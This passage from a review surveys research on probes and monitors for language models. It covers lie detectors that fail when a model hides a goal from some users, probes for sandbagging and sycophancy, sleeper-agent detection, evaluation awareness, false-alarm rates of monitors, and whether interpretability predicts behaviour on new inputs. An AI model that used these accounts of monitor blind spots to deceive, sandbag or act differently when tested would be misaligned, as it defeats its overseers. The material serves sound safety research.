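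The eighth model promoted a fictional company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied this goal to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when the model made them to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal while talking to free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would have learned nothing about the goal.

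### What failing probes may have learned

A probe learns any difference between its positive and negative examples that helps to separate them, which may not be the difference the developer intended. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this by removing text that reveals the behaviour, such as an instruction in the system prompt or an admission in the model's reasoning. It covered bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Removing the evidence lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. On models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 when the evidence was present, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. Guessing would score 0.5.

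*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Without the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes gave most harmless requests higher scores than malicious ones, so they must have still responded to some difference between the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to identify what lie detectors respond to instead of lies. They tested eight earlier probes on three models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each false answer had a matching true answer that the model gave as an ordinary assistant. In this version, a probe can succeed by recognizing the character's system prompt, because only false answers follow it. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after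 the character's prompt.

Another test used prompts where the true answer breaks an instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, the instruction might be to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" as the true answer and "[11]" as the false one. A probe that detects obedience instead of honesty will give "[11]" the higher honesty score. The table shows the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

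| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's honesty-instruction probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on paired answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Anthropic's 2024 probe | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored well below 0.5 on the obedience test, so they usually rated the obedient false answer as more honest than the disobedient true one. The exception was a probe whose scores were reversed on other tests. This failure makes sense because in most training data the honest answer also follows instructions.

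The new probe was trained on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer. In this data, the true answer is not always the obedient one, so the perfect score in the last column is expected. The result with the same character prompt is more informative, because the training data included no such characters. But removing the known confusions may not be enough. On Gemma 4, the did-you-lie probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 with the same character prompt.

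That test also uses an artificial input, since the model would not normally give the true answer while playing the character, and this may cause some of the errors. It is also debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because users receive the same false information either way, but a probe that followed the character's beliefs would be correct under another definition.

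Anthropic's probe has the smallest training set, a single artificial pair. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built it to catch *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. They asked "Are you a helpful AI?", inserted "yes" and "no" as answers, and used the difference between the two activations as the probe. The study was an influential early success because this pair was enough to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probe's poor scores in the table are consistent with that result, because playing a character is a different behaviour from the planted one. But they suggest that the direction is specific to sleeper agents and doesn't represent dishonesty in general.

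### Tests and real use

Developers usually set a monitor's threshold using prompts written or collected for testing. If the model processes these prompts differently from real users' prompts, the threshold may be wrong from the first day of use.

There is evidence that models process test contexts and real-use contexts differently. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from the difference between a model's average activations in the two. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) applied similar probes to 35 open models and found a strong signal, usually clearest a little before the middle layer. But pushing activations along the probe direction at a single layer barely changed the models' behaviour.

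These probes may respond to a prompt's format rather than to whether it is a test, because test questions often have multiple-choice options and real requests rarely do. To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real requests to chatbots as benchmark questions. The probes used Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the prompts. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

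| Prompts | Probe trained on rows 1 and 3 | Probe trained on all four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognize the format. Devbunova sees the second probe's success as a sign that a probe can learn the context once training separates context from format. But the second probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognize each source. It is still unclear whether models represent being tested or only features that tests tend to have.

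A threshold set on one collection of prompts can produce more false alarms on another, whatever the reason for the difference between them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds that allowed false alarms on 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. A linear probe on Llama-2 raised false alarms on 19.8% of the real users' prompts. A more elaborate detector, which compares a prompt's activations with stored examples, had false-alarm rates between 11.6% and 27.2% on four models.

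Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms closer to the limit, but it also showed that the detectors missed most attacks of some kinds, even where AUROC was high. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring false alarms on realistic traffic and reporting a detection rate for each kind of attack.

Gao (2026) found in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor's threshold can produce more or fewer false alarms than intended. On data from the high-stakes study by McKenzie and colleagues, a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms produced 1%, and the probe caught half of the high-stakes cases. In a test with an agent that read malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output, one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. A second probe, set to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7%. Both tests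 used one small model and few cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A monitor may check an agent many times during one task, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks of a harmless task will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Developers therefore have to set the threshold using the highest score in each task instead of treating every check as a separate example. Gao calculates that they need at least 59 independent harmless tasks to limit false alarms to 5% of harmless tasks with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds only if those tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks the agent will perform in use.

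## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from familiar ones

Developers cannot collect examples of every situation in which people will use a model, so they would like to study its internals on the inputs they have and predict what it will do on others. Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability can become a "test set for safety" in this sense, but point out that its explanations would have to hold off-distribution. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is also a hard test of an explanation, because the prediction can fail even after researchers have adjusted the explanation to fit the inputs it came from. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that researchers cannot use interpretability to evaluate models until its claims pass tests like this.

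### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network could solve the task by counting, accepting any string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. It could also check the nesting, rejecting any string in which more parentheses have closed than opened at some point. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the training data equally well. The researchers then tested the networks on strings that satisfied only one of the rules.

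| String | Kind used in training? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| `((()` | Yes | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| `())(` | No | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `))((` | No | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

All the networks labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they behaved very differently on unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six always followed the counting rule, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and 18 followed the rule in the last column, which accepts any string that starts with an opening parenthesis. These 18 cannot have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to override it only on familiar strings.

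To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. In some networks, a head's attention at the end of the string distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened from all the others. Of the two rules, only the nesting rule needs this information. The researchers therefore predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule if it had a head that made this distinction on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

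Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

Li and colleagues also tested whether they could make the same predictions without looking inside the networks. When they left out networks at random, the presence of a head predicted the nesting rule with an AUROC of 0.85, while a predictor that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. The single-layer networks raised both scores because they never had such heads and never learned the nesting rule. They then left out all the networks that shared a particular combination of settings. The AUROC fell to 0.54 for the settings, which made them almost useless, and to 0.73 for the heads. This second test better measures what the attention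 patterns add, and its result is much less impressive than the 96%.

In a second task, 79 larger networks, each with about 19 million weights, turned English statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

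In 59 of these networks, an early head attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences, and 76% of those networks followed the second rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 networks also did. The head's attention therefore helped predict which rule a network would follow, but many predictions based on it would have been wrong.

### A good predictor need not be a cause

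To test whether the networks used these attention patterns, the researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. In the parenthesis networks, the effect depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to positions where too many parentheses have closed. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the change, as expected if the pattern helps carry out the rule.

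*Sign-matching* heads attend to those positions if the string also ends at one of them, and otherwise attend to the other positions. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the pattern was removed. In the question-forming networks, removing the pattern from the relevant heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point.

An attention pattern can therefore indicate that a network follows a rule without helping to carry out that rule. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is linked to a different response to painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change their response. Similarly, the training that leads a network to the nesting rule may produce sign-matching heads as a side effect.

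The reversal depends on sorting the heads by their attention on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured the violating positions on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their attention on familiar strings, as anyone making a prediction would have to, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

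The experiment also shows that causal tests run only on familiar inputs can mislead. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that the patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that make up for the loss on familiar inputs but are unreliable on other inputs.

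### Checking whether the usual mechanism produced an answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to use causal mechanisms inside a language model to predict which of its answers to altered prompts would be right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, first uses distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that carries a key piece of information, such as the country a city is in. Suppose the model then answers "Japan" to an unusual prompt about Osaka:

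1. Store that part of the activations from the unusual prompt.
2. Copy it into ordinary prompts about other cities, all of which the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the answer changes to "Japan".

If the answer nearly always changes, the model probably reached "Japan" through its usual mechanism, so the method predicts that the answer is right. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably reached "Japan" through a different mechanism. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the unusual prompt.

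The researchers compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with a probe trained on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be right. Each cell of the table gives a method's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, first on familiar prompts and then on altered ones. The figures for confidence are the best of four versions.

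| Task | Alteration | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that isn't repeated | Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Another currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | Both worked examples from Suriname | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
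| Answer multiple-choice questions | Misleading extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Avoid identifying Harry Potter passages | Reworded prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe matched or beat counterfactual simulation in three of the five tasks, but after the alterations it was worse in all five. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations the researchers tried.

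Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence depends on how much the alteration lowers the model's accuracy. In the city task, each question followed two worked examples. When both examples were from Vietnam, the model still answered 89% of questions correctly, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors about equally well (scores of 0.933 and 0.932). When both were from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, but the score for counterfactual simulation barely changed (0.931).

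Distributed alignment search can find misleading directions, as Makelov and colleagues warned. That is less of a concern here, because Huang and colleagues checked their predictions against the model's answers to real prompts. A direction unrelated to the model's usual mechanism would be unlikely to predict those answers so well.

The method needs a good hypothesis about how the model performs the task. The researchers took theirs from earlier studies, and the results were strongest for the name task, whose mechanism is well understood. For the multiple-choice questions, they knew little beyond the questions' shared format, and counterfactual simulation was only slightly better than confidence.

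Huang and colleagues also found that copying some early-layer activations between prompts strongly affected the answers, even though those activations barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that the model computes the information in these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues write that only features a model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. The question-forming networks seem to contradict this, because patterns in some of their attention heads predicted which rule a network followed, even though removing those patterns changed almost nothing. The reliability of that prediction is debatable, though, since its AUROC was 0.76 on networks left out of the fitting.

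The two studies mostly answer different questions. Li and colleagues compared many networks and asked which rule each had learned. A side effect is enough to identify the rule if the training that produces the rule usually produces the side effect too. Huang and colleagues asked whether one model had used its usual mechanism for a particular answer. A side effect is less useful for that question, because it may still be present when the mechanism fails.

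Neither study tested whether causes also predict better than side effects across networks. Researchers could test this with the parenthesis networks by checking whether heads that support the nesting rule predict it better than other heads do under new training settings.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* They compared 48 image classifiers by their *circuits*, the components and connections a network uses for a particular class. A network scores high if it uses similar circuits for the same class across picture styles and different circuits for different classes. The score's rank correlation with accuracy on a style left out of training was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations.

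This suggests that the structure of the computation carries information that activations miss, but the other measures also didn't separate similarity within a class from similarity between classes. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, but the proof assumes that networks with higher accuracy have higher scores, which is the claim that most needs testing.

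### Comparing a model's internal state with its answer

A probe can transfer well if it is trained to read the right information. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave language models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action, followed by some irrelevant text and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs were random, so a model could find the answer only in the prompt. The researchers trained a probe to read the correct action from the model's activations. When the models answered wrongly, the probe still identified the correct action with accuracy above the one-in-eight chance level, by an average of 19.6 percentage points across 14 models.

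They then used the probe to detect errors. The score is the probe's confidence if its answer matches the model's, and minus that confidence if the answers differ. Across 16 models, this score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement, so the benefit came from comparing the two answers.

To test transfer, the researchers froze the probe and changed one feature of the prompts at a time for six models: the vocabulary, the wording of the irrelevant text or the amount of interference. The probe's score beat the model's confidence in all 18 cases, by an average of 0.100, compared with 0.120 for the same models on unchanged prompts. When two features changed at once, the average advantage fell to about 0.07, and for one model the probe's score became worse than confidence, by 0.081 and 0.149.

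Ravulapalli and colleagues do not explain how a probe trained to choose from a fixed list of actions handles new vocabulary. Leaving out the vocabulary change lowers the average only to 0.095. A bigger gap is that, on the altered prompts, they compared the probe only with confidence. On unchanged prompts, the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible answers, was about as good as the probe's score and needs no probe.

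Huang and colleagues' probe may have transferred less well because it learned to predict correctness directly. Signs that an answer is wrong can differ between kinds of prompt, whereas a mismatch between the model's internal information and its answer indicates an error in any prompt where the probe can still read that information.

### Large models and unknown changes

These studies show that activations on familiar inputs can carry information about behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They provide much less evidence about what someone could predict for a large model in an unforeseen situation. The parenthesis networks had at most 153,000 weights, and Li and colleagues expect individual heads to be less informative in larger models. They also trained hundreds of networks to establish that the heads were a useful sign, which nobody can do with a leading language model.

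In all three studies of prediction by probes, heads or causal features, the researchers also chose the unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues altered details that shouldn't affect the task, so they knew which mechanism ought to stay in place. Li and colleagues knew the two main candidate rules before they looked for signs of them. Even so, they had to test their networks on unfamiliar strings to discover that 18 of them followed the first-symbol rule. The absence of a head associated with the nesting rule would have correctly suggested that these networks didn't follow that rule, but not what they would do instead.

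Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, show how much harder prediction becomes when the rule is unknown. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten listed facts. A second language model was given ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict the rest. When the copies gave no explanation or a misleading one, tools based on gradients raised the second model's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The test inputs were of the same kind as the ten examples, so the task involved no distribution shift.

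One encouraging case comes from a large model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found attention heads that attend to the previous line break to count the characters since then. On a wider range of text, the same heads also attended to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code.

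The researchers predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count, and it did. A line break was no longer the model's top prediction. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. Knowing the mechanism led the researchers to a failure that ordinary prose would probably never have revealed. But they found the clue by looking at text beyond the original task, and one correct prediction doesn't show how often such predictions fail.

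A competition now tests such predictions on much stronger models. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions, for example with different side lengths in a triangle. In early tests on a model with 8 billion weights, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error are 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so it is uncertain which method is better. Submissions closed on 25 October 2026, and the organizers have scheduled a workshop for 11 December, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website.

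The entrants know what kind of alteration each prediction concerns. For a stricter test, one team could study a model on familiar inputs and publish its predictions before a second team chose the alterations. This test would still reveal only the failures the second team thought to look for. If a behaviour doesn't show up in the activations on familiar inputs, as with the second term of the two-input unit introduced earlier, the first team could predict it only by reading the network's weights or by trying inputs outside the familiar range.
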